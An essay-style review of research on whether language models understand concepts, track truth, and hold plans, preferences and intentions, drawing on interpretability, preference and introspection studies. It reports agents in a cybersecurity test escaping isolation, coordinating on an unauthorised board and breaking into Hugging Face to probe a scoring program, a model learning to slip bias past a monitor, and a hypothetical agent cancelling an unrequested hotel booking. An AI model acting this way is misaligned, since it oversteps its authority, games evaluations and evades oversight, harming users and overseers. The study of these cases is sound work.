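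One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The list at the middle layers included "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" and left everything else the same, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 two-step questions, a swap of this kind made the predicted new answer the model's top answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A random disturbance would hardly ever produce the number of legs on a specific other animal, so these rates are high. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have reached those answers in another way or the lens may have captured its representation badly.

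Swapping the animals typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs. If the "spider" representation already contained some of the answer, so that replacing it also inserted a 6, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part the lens could express in words and a remainder. The expressible part made up only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from reactivating the expressible part, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

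A model can use the same representation to answer different questions. When researchers swapped the representation of "France" for that of "China", the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed to the correct ones for China. Across a wider set of concepts and questions, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and worst for number words.

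Much of what the model does bypasses these representations. In one experiment, researchers swapped the model's representation of "Spanish" for "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore had information about the language in at least two forms, and only one of them affected its answers to questions about the language.

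The lens finds representations through their effect on words, so the one for "spider" might stand only for the word. The swaps make this less plausible, since replacing "spider" changes the number of legs in the model's answer. In another example, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and swapped the model's representations of the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer". The answer changed to the Chinese word for "long", so the representations evidently aren't tied to one language. All these results are still compatible with the view that a model has only learned how words in several languages relate to one another, but those relations would have to include a lot of what people know about spiders.

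The paper describes the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, the lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token. The paper takes no position on whether the model experiences anything, and it doesn't claim that the model has the full structure that neuroscientists attribute to the brain's workspace. The researchers were studying their own company's models, although readouts from some open models are available for others to examine.

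### Looking for truth

If models represent facts, they might also represent whether a statement is true. Researchers have trained probes to detect this from a model's activity, which would help catch false answers.

Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negations of their training statements, and that the probes did worse than chance. This is odd, because it means that reversing the probes' verdicts would have beaten a coin toss. It could happen if a probe had learned only that "Paris" goes with "France". The probe would correctly accept "Paris is the capital of France" but get every negated sentence wrong, accepting the false "Paris is not the capital of France" and rejecting the true "Paris is not the capital of Japan".

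The failure shows that the probes had found something that only correlated with truth in their training sentences. The models may still represent truth, since a probe can miss a representation that exists. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four requirements for a belief-like representation. It should track the truth, be logically coherent, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model writes. They argue that current methods don't meet this standard.

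Later work explained at least part of the problem with negation. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that several models had one direction in their activity that separated true statements from false ones, whether negated or not, and another that separated them the opposite way when the statements were negated. A probe trained only on plain statements mixes up the two directions. Training on both plain and negated statements separated them and produced a probe that generalised much better. Marks and Tegmark also found that they could make a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing its activity. So there is some evidence that models both contain information about truth and use it. But these studies mostly used short factual sentences, and a representation that works for capitals and chemical elements might not work for a disputed diagnosis.

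### How far up the tiers the evidence goes

In full-size models, conceptual understanding is the best supported of Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers. Besides the representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, they describe one of eyes that responds to written descriptions in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. Researchers still debate whether the usual tools for extracting such features find a model's own representations or partly impose them, but the successful swaps would be hard to explain if models had no such representations.

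For state-of-the-world understanding, the Dallas and spider questions are good evidence that models connect representations into facts and use one fact to reach another. There is weaker evidence that models keep track of changing facts. The clearest demonstration is still Othello-GPT, which only tracks a board with 64 squares.

The cleanest case of principled understanding also comes from a tiny network, the one that learned addition on a number circle. Its circle had 113 numbers, so 55 plus 71 came to 13. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. It had developed a general method, and its memorised answers faded. Haiku's addition is messier. It combines estimates with final digits, which goes well beyond memorising sums but is hardly the single compact procedure this tier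 requires.

Other mechanisms in a model can override a sound one. For example, researchers found a mechanism that handles the logical form of syllogisms, such as "All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C". But models were less likely to accept a valid syllogism that described apples as "institutions" than one that described them as fruits, because mechanisms that respond to plausibility overrode the one that responds to logic.

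Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and work by Merullo and colleagues suggests that the mechanisms can be partly separated. When Merullo's team removed the weights that mattered only for a few kinds of input, the model largely stopped reciting memorised text and became worse at answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a document it was given.

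A mixture of this kind can't by itself rule out understanding, because people have one too. They also judge an invalid argument more favourably when they believe its conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice when a shortcut is misleading them and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases, whereas the mechanisms in a language model seem to have no central control. That difference is real within a single pass through the network, but it is less clear when a model writes out its reasoning and then revises it, because the model can check in one pass an answer that a shortcut produced in the previous one.

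## Deciding what would count as an intention

When researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude, they changed a state that was apparently about spiders. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. The term is misleading, since this property has little to do with intending to do something. A belief that it rained yesterday has intentionality because it is about yesterday's weather, which nobody can intend.

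A falling barometer represents a coming storm without intending one. In the same way, a model's internal states may well have intentionality, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that the model is an intentional system and therefore does things intentionally. The inference from intention to intentionality is sounder. An intention to book a flight has to be about a flight, so if Searle is right that a computer's symbols mean nothing to the computer, it can't intend to book one. The terms used in the literature make intentionality and intention easy to confuse. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional system" means a system with beliefs and desires, while Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses "intentionality" for the ability to act for reasons.

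### A flight and a hotel room

Suppose a woman uses an AI agent that can read her email and manage her bookings. She asks it to put her on Thursday's flight to Lisbon instead of Wednesday's. The agent books the flight and also cancels her hotel room for Wednesday night. She hadn't mentioned the room, which she had promised to a colleague.

Her intention is enough to explain the new flight. The cancellation is harder to explain because nobody asked for it, yet it looks more purposeful than a glitch such as a misspelt name. Whether the agent intended it depends on how strictly we define intention.

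### From prediction to planning

Dennett's standard is the least demanding. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them lets us predict it well. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes his definition, which covers anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. Goldstein and Levinstein explain how to identify a system's beliefs and desires. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. If the agent wants the woman's bookings to fit her new flight and believes that nobody needs the room, we can predict the cancellation, and also that it will move her airport taxi to Thursday.

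Not every system passes this test. Dung points out that thinking of a chess program as wanting to capture the queen helps us predict what it will do, but supposing that a pocket calculator wants to get sums right does not.

List is concerned that Dennett's standard makes agency seem to be in the eye of the beholder. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) accept a similar view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, where they argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. Dung replies that we need the intentional stance to notice the patterns in behaviour, but the patterns themselves are objective. This seems right, but it doesn't help with Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up every reply. Its conversation would be just as predictable in terms of beliefs and desires as a person's, so anyone who thinks Blockhead wants nothing needs a stricter standard.

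A stricter standard requires beliefs and desires to be internal states that cause the action, as in the philosopher Donald Davidson's theory that an agent's reasons cause what it does. The agent would need one state that represents the room as unneeded and another that favours saving the woman money, and it would have to cancel because of them. This is fairly easy to investigate in some agents. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini describe agents that keep their beliefs, desires and plans in files as ordinary sentences. If a researcher deleted the sentence "Avoid paying for unused rooms" and the agent still cancelled, that would show the sentence wasn't the reason.

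Even an internal cause may be only a habit, perhaps formed because changing the hotel after changing a flight usually earned a reward in training. Dung distinguishes habitual control, in which a system learns which actions tend to work in which situations, from goal-directed control, in which it separately represents what an action will bring about and how valuable that is. One test is to tell the agent that a colleague will be sleeping in the room. If the agent is under goal-directed control, the cancellations should stop without further training, whereas a strong habit might continue.

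The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks an intention is more than a belief plus a desire. A person can want to spend Thursday in Lisbon and also want to spend it at home, but she can't sensibly intend both. On his planning theory, an intention settles a question and constrains later choices. Once she has settled on Thursday's flight, she stops comparing flights, works out how to get to the airport and turns down a lunch at home. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) uses this theory as a basis for measuring agency in chatbots. The agent would meet Bratman's standard if it adopted the cancellation as a step in a plan and then acted accordingly, for instance by phoning the hotel after the website failed. If it cancelled the room and then emailed the hotel about a late arrival on Wednesday, it probably hadn't settled anything.

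### Learning what actions are good for

Patrick Butlin's test for agency concerns how a system came to act as it does. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, a system counts as an agent if it responds to "instrumental value", meaning it can learn to choose actions because they help it reach a goal over several steps. The teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* add that this rules out image classifiers, which only learn to match inputs with outputs, and systems whose useful behaviour comes entirely from their designers' knowledge.

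*Instrumentality makes agents agenty* explains why pretraining alone is a doubtful case of intention. A predictor is scored immediately after each prediction, so it has no apparent incentive to take steps that only help later. In contrast, almost everything a program must learn to play a game with thousands of moves before any reward consists of such steps.

According to the slides, Butlin considers a basic chatbot a borderline case and accepts, with reservations, one trained on human ratings. He more readily accepts the 25 simulated characters of Smallville, a virtual town from 2023 in which a language model with a memory store chose what each character did. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and coordinated the event. Agents since trained on long tasks with automatic checks should pass even more clearly. The test is weaker than Bratman's in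 one respect, because a game-playing program can pass it without committing to a plan.

Butlin requires more for desire. In Warren Quinn's example, Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on every radio he finds, though he sees nothing good about having them on. It seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on, so Butlin adds two conditions. The system must use its goals in practical reasoning, where an action counts as a mistake if it doesn't serve them. It must also have acquired the goals through a process that tends to make them fit together. People go through such a process when frustration leads them to give up one of two conflicting desires. The characters in Smallville fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals.

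Failing these conditions doesn't show that a system has no intentions. A clerk can intend to book a flight for a boss whose trip she doesn't care about. But she presumably cares about keeping her job, and it isn't clear that the agent cares about anything comparable.

Dung doesn't think a single scale can capture agency, and gives each system a profile on five dimensions. The travel agent's would look roughly like this:

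- **Goal-directedness:** at least minimal, since attributing goals to it helps to predict it.
- **Autonomy:** low, because it starts only when someone prompts it, whereas a cat needs no invitation.
- **Efficacy:** moderate, because it can change bookings itself. Dung gave plain language models almost no credit here, since they only produce text for someone else to act on.
- **Planning:** some, if training has taught it to take steps that pay off later.
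- **Acting for reasons:** doubtful, because Dung suggests that this may require the ability to reflect on one's reasons and then endorse or reject them.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses dimensions that are easier to observe: whether a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without asking, and whether it persists when it meets obstacles. Cancelling the room without asking would count towards the second, but it shows little about whether the agent had a reason.

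### Whose intention it would be

The trained model is one candidate, since its weights could contain a general tendency to please users. *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests measuring coherence by how similar a system's goal is across different decisions. The same goal might explain why a model tidies up one user's bookings and flatters another user about their politics. But the weights can't contain an intention to cancel this room, because they stopped changing before the woman booked it. That intention could exist only in the model's activity and context during this task.

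In 2023, Murray Shanahan and co-authors proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, if anything intends to cancel the room, it is the helpful assistant being played, much as Macbeth, not the actor, intends to kill Duncan. In one of their examples, a chatbot plays twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but the model may not have settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

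This matters for Bratman's standard. If someone reran the task from just after the flight booking and the agent cancelled the room only half the time, it would be hard to argue that the agent had already settled on cancelling it. A model that writes down its object or plan at the start is different, because everything it does later can depend on what it wrote. The comparison with acting also has limits, since an actor who walks off with a real wallet while playing a thief has still taken it, and the hotel room is really gone. Changing the character would help decide between the first two answers. If a surly assistant tidied up bookings just as the cheerful one did, the tendency would probably belong to the trained model.

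The developer is a weaker candidate. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model has a function because its designers intended one, and the travel agent's developers presumably intended it to complete travel tasks. But they had no beliefs about this room. The slides describe a condition from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that rules out a marionette having a mind, because a puppeteer's beliefs and desires about each movement explain it. The cancellation would look more like a puppet's movement if an engineer had written a rule to cancel any hotel night before a new flight, but nobody did.

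The user intended to change her flight, and perhaps to make her other bookings fit the new one. She didn't intend to cancel a room she had promised to someone. So either nothing intended the cancellation or the agent did, whether we attribute that intention to the model or to its character.

### Whether answering already takes an intention

Cappelen and Dever make the most ambitious case for crediting AI models with intentions, arguing from our everyday talk of models answering questions. Their argument depends on holism about the mind, the idea that if we are justified in attributing one mental act, we are also justified in attributing the other mental states it presupposes. The same reasoning applies when someone says of a model, "it cancelled my hotel room". A sceptic has to explain why cancelling the room would be good evidence of an intention in a human clerk, whose brain we don't examine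 either, but not in a model.

People have mistakenly attributed mental states to things before. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, mention an experiment in which people watched moving triangles and circles and described pursuit, fear and escape. They also discuss ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but survives with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that a model's accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that even perfect consistency might only strengthen the illusion. The first reply is less convincing, because people's accuracy also declines in long conversations. The second shows only that the impression could be mistaken, which is also true of our impressions of other people.

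Paul Grice's theory of communication gives sceptics a more specific objection. On his account, a speaker who means something intends to produce some response in the listener, intends the listener to recognise this, and intends that recognition to be part of the listener's reason for responding. If answering requires all this, calling a model's output an answer assumes that the model has intentions, which is the point in dispute. But a three-year-old who is asked where her shoe is and says it is under the bed has answered the question, and she may have no intentions about what her mother recognises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes alternatives to Grice that explain meaning by the function of expressions or by social norms.

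Millière and Buckner report that Attah (2025) rejects the claim that models lack communicative intentions. He argues that Grice's requirements are too demanding and that a model's architecture can support such intentions if intentions are defined by the role they play. On this view, a state that leads a model to select words for their effect on the reader might count as an intention. This seems plausible, but whether a particular model has such a state is an empirical question.

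Cappelen and Dever argue that models answer questions and therefore have intentions. This inference fails if social norms are enough to make something an answer, because a model could then answer questions without intending anything. If answering does require an intention, a sceptic can say that models only seem to answer. Their argument works only if the everyday word "answer" implies an intention and can still be safely applied to models. They might be able to show this, but ordinary usage alone doesn't.

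### Borrowed goals and unstable ones

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think a system that only produces text could have intentions, since a person whose whole life consisted of text could still have them. They also find it suggestive that models adjust their play in games such as the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a division of some money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. GPT-4 tended to accept less as the responder if it had previously been the proposer. This might show that it appreciated the other player's position, but it might equally show that whatever is in the context influences its choices. Coding agents are better evidence because they often write a plan, follow it over many steps and try again when something fails.

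Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the question open. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, and without a memory store it starts each session from nothing. They worry most that slightly rewording a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to attribute any unified goal to it. They consider the reply that each session produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and doesn't share the goals of the one that wrote a poem yesterday. This reply works reasonably well for intentions, which need last only as long as the task, but less well if rewording a request changes what the agent seems to be pursuing within that task.

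Other philosophers deny that current systems are agents. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, classify language models as automata that handle language. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that AI systems are rigidly confined to pre-programmed objectives and therefore lack true goal-directed behaviour. This argument is persuasive for a thermostat but less so for the travel agent, since nobody programmed it to cancel hotel rooms. Formosa and colleagues could answer that training still shaped that tendency. But evolution and upbringing shaped ours, so they would need to explain how training differs. They could do so with Butlin's requirement that goals come to fit together.

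The disagreement about the hotel room is therefore partly about which of these observations is needed:

| Standard | What one would have to observe |
|---|---|
| Dennett | Attributing goals and beliefs to the agent predicts its behaviour in new situations better than a simpler description does |
| Beliefs and desires as internal causes | Altering the state that represents the room as unneeded, or the one that favours saving money, stops the cancellation |
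| Bratman | The agent settles on cancelling, avoids steps that conflict with it and finds another way if the first attempt fails |
| Butlin, for agency | Feedback has made the agent better at choosing steps that are useful only because of what they lead to |
| Butlin, for desire | The agent also judges actions by whether they serve its goals, and learning brings conflicting goals into line |
| Dung | A separate result on each dimension; for acting for reasons, the agent can examine the reason that moved it and drop it if it is a bad one |
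| Grice, for communicative intentions | The agent chooses its words to affect what the reader thinks, and relies on the reader recognising this |

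## Testing whether models have plans and goals

A single action, such as cancelling a hotel room, is too little evidence to show that an agent intended anything, so researchers need behaviour they can repeat and vary. They have tested whether models have consistent preferences, form plans before writing the words that carry them out, can tell what they meant to say, and persist in long tasks. Most of these studies used different models, so a model that passed one test may never have been given the others.

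### Consistent preferences

Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water. If a model's choices are this consistent across hundreds of outcomes, we can predict them from a single ranking, which partly meets Dennett's standard.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such rankings in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them by answering "A" or "B". They presented the pairs in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome. Then they looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would account for the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

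P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%.

These utilities were better in larger models at predicting choices that the researchers had left out of the calculation. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly.

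Averaging over both orders can hide how much the order affects a model's choices. Suppose a model chooses A over B 9 times in 10 when A comes first and 3 times in 10 when A comes second. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for A. A model that chose A 6 times in 10 in either order would have the same average, but the first model usually picks whichever option comes first. Converting the results to log-odds separates the two effects. The log-odds of choosing A are ln(9/1) = 2.20 when A comes first and ln(3/7) = −0.85 when it comes second. Half their sum, about 0.67, measures the preference for A itself. Half their difference, about 1.52, measures the preference for the first option, which is more than twice as strong.

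Mazeika and colleagues think models use position to express indifference when they aren't allowed to say they have no preference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always chose whichever was listed as option A. But it consistently chose the money when the researchers raised it to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Indifference explains that case well, and averaging over both orders also made the utilities fit better in many models. The explanation works less well for the model in the example above, which isn't indifferent but whose answer still depends mostly on the order. A user who asks that model only once may mistake the effect of the order for a preference.

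In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of lives from different countries with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer every time, for all 11 countries. In their survey experiments, which tested five models on other questions, changes such as reversing the order of the answer options often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

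GPT-4o may still be biased despite its neutral answers. Developers train models to say that all lives are equally valuable, and people who give the same answer on a questionnaire may still discriminate when hiring. But a preference that appears only when the model has to choose is weak evidence of a goal. Mazeika and colleagues found that rankings stayed much the same when they relabelled the options or put the question after pages of programming work. The preferences seem fairly stable within the forced-choice format but much less stable outside it.

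### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a stricter test of consistency on seven open models. If a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. The models' choices broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed and randomised the labels. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

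Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model may switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each. It will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, though no single ranking contains a cycle. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted the language models' choices better than one with a single ranking.

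This conflicts with *Utility Engineering* less than it seems to. The utilities there can be noisier for some outcomes than for others, and unequal noise is enough to break the stricter rule even if there is only one ranking. But unequal noise can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete. Similar inconsistencies also appeared when models compared the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order. OLMo 3 7B, a small model, needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for the cities but only about two and a half for the moral dilemmas. Some of the rankings may therefore be different ways of guessing rather than different values.

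### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

A person who badly wants to save whales will probably write a better essay if the prize is a donation to a whale charity. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven models for this effect. It first reproduced the earlier finding, with utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models compared the results without knowing which outcome each piece of work was meant to fund.

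| Comparison | How often the first version won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea to make an effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure has a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so it could easily be due to chance. The models were able to improve, since they wrote better when the prompt urged them to, but they didn't do so for outcomes they had ranked highly.

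The models may have done equally good work because developers train them to write well regardless of the consequences, as a conscientious translator might whatever the client plans to do with the money. They may also not have treated the sponsor's promise as real. The last row of the table complicates both explanations, because models did worse work when success would fund something harmful. But the researchers deliberately picked causes that models had probably learned to avoid in post-training, so the worse work could be a trained reaction to those topics.

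The results weaken the inference from a consistent ranking to a goal. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence for that inference. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But those answers are also statements of preference, so they don't show that the ranking affects how a model does its work.

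### Picking a rhyme before writing the line

Anthropic gives the example of a couplet by Claude whose lines end with "grab it" and "rabbit". The second line has to make sense as well as rhyme. Anthropic's researchers had guessed that Claude wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only near the end of the line.

Researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity at the line break in a rhyming poem, before it wrote the second line. Representations of possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Earlier words in the line also changed, including "like", which had set up the comparison with a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted the representation of a word such as "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.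 It usually wrote a sensible line leading up to the word, even though the word often didn't rhyme.

This is a causal intervention, like the swap of "spider" for "ant", but it changed a word the model had not yet written. The model had been preparing for the end of the line, even though its training objective scores one token at a time.

The finding is less clear for other models. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three families of open models at more than ten sizes. Using probes, they could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, more easily in larger models. But only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information to write the next line. The other models apparently didn't use it at that point.

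*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a representation counts as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple sentences. For example, a representation of "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a" before it, and removing that representation changes what they write. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones rarely planned far ahead.

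*What's the plan?* reports more positive results: in many models, changing the internal activity can alter rhymes and answers to questions. The results are compatible if many models can prepare for a word when researchers push them towards it but don't often do so unprompted. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* supports this explanation, because pushing models towards a word produced some planning, with more in larger models.

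On Bratman's account, an intention must settle what to do. At the line break, Haiku had at least two candidate rhymes active, so it may have had something closer to a shortlist than a decision. As with the hotel booking, one could test this by rerunning the model from the same point, perhaps with small changes to the next few words, and counting how often "rabbit" came up. The plan also lasts for only one line, and the aim of rhyming came from the request for a poem, though the choice of "rabbit" did not.

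### A word the model did not choose

Software can insert words into a model's reply as if the model had written them. If someone inserts "bread" where it makes no sense and then asks Claude Opus 4.1 whether it meant to say that, the model typically answers that it was an accident. This isn't surprising, because anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" doesn't fit.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic made the test more informative in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He left the conversation unchanged but injected a representation of "bread" into the model's activity at a point before the word appeared. The model then accepted the word as intentional instead of disowning it. Since the visible text was the same with and without the injection, the model's answer must have depended on its earlier internal state. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed this effect most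 strongly, and some other models showed it more weakly.

The model may have checked whether it had been about to say "bread", which is at least part of what people do when they decide whether they misspoke. Or the injection may have made bread seem relevant to the whole conversation, so that the word no longer looked out of place. In that case, the model judged how well the word fitted and didn't consult anything like an intention. The study acknowledges that its results are compatible with many mechanisms.

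In a different test from the same study, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activity and asked whether they noticed one. At the injection strength and layer that worked best, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, which is the study's best-known success rate. When he injected nothing, the standard Claude models never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials.

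At these rates, a model's denial that it has a particular thought is very weak evidence, much weaker than a correct report of one. Suppose there is an even chance that someone has injected a thought. If the model denies noticing one, the chance falls only to 0.8/1.8, or 44%. If it correctly names the thought, the chance rises to nearly 100%. Even if the true rate of false alarms were 3%, which 100 trials without a false alarm can't rule out, the chance would still be 0.2/0.23, or 87%.

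In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this test with large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened, but they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept and tended to name common, concrete things instead. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found no false alarms, and detection worked best when the model was playing the assistant role it had learned in post-training. They infer that the ability comes largely from post-training.

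A model might be able to disown "bread" just by noticing that something is wrong. That would not be enough for it to report why it had said something, as in Haiku's false account of its own addition.

In another experiment, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The models represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to, though the representation was above its normal level in both cases. Every model he tested showed this difference, even though the copied text didn't reflect the instruction. This suggests that models have some control over their internal states, but the aim in this experiment came from the instruction.

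### Keeping at a task

A model can fail a long task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They tested a model on parts of a task, estimated how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compared the estimate with its actual performance.

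Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks whose heights it must measure. Choosing blocks at random would give a tower of 60 centimetres. Given how accurately the model can measure and stack, it should reach 100 centimetres, but it reaches 90. Its abilities allow a gain of 40 centimetres over random choice, and it achieves 30, so its goal-directedness score is 0.75. A weaker model that should reach only 80 centimetres, and does, would score 1, because goal-directedness here means how fully a model uses the skill it has.

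Everitt and colleagues found that most models were not fully goal-directed, that a model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and that encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. Pleas for effort had a large effect in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, but the two results may both be right, because making an essay longer and more polished is easier than repeatedly measuring blocks.

A low score can also mean that the model lacks an ability the separate tests didn't measure. For example, a model that measures one block well may lose track of the measurements when there are twenty. The method measures only how hard a model pursues a goal that someone has given it, so it can't detect any goals of the model's own.

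### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, which evaluates AI agents, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

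METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. This claim about a goal is fairly specific, so it can be tested. Agents that wanted to understand the scoring should have lost interest once they understood it, even if there were answers left to take, while agents that wanted the answers should have kept taking them.

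The incident is much stronger evidence of goal-directed behaviour than a preference on a questionnaire. The agents carried out many steps over a long period, and information about a scoring program is useful mainly as a means to something else. Such behaviour is relevant to Butlin's test for agency, but the test also requires the agents to have learned to choose such steps through feedback. Training on automatically checked tasks could well have taught them that knowing how a checker works is useful, though this explanation is a guess.

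The 700 agents are weaker evidence than 700 independent cases would be, because they read the same messages and one agent's suggestion could have drawn in many others. About 500 other agents didn't take part. If all the agents ran on the same model, something in their different contexts must have made the difference, so a fixed drive in the weights can't be the whole explanation.

Inferring agents' motives from what they write is also risky, because written reasoning is unreliable. Messages between agents are somewhat better evidence, because other agents act on them. If one agent asks for help understanding the scoring and others respond by investigating it, the stated aim is helping to organise what they do, whatever else is going on inside them.

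### The comparison with signing apes

In the 1970s, several research teams taught chimpanzees to use signs from American Sign Language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan. Some people thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, later studied videos and found that Nim often imitated signs his teachers had just made.

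In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) see the same mistakes in research on "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. They argue that researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, attribute human traits too readily and lack a clear theory of what they are testing. Freire and colleagues describe one explanation for the second mistake. People may be inclined to see agents where there are none because our ancestors risked less by mistaking a bush for a predator than by missing a real one.

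The complaint about anecdotes applies to only some of the evidence. The preference studies compared thousands of choices, and the introspection study included trials with no injection. The rhyme study measured its main success rate on a random sample of poems, though its detailed traces were selected examples. The Hugging Face incident is a single case, however thoroughly METR investigated it.

It is harder to tell a goal from a habit that looks like one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. The paper raises the same doubt about a model that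 learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor, but it may have had no representation of the monitor or of what the monitor would detect.

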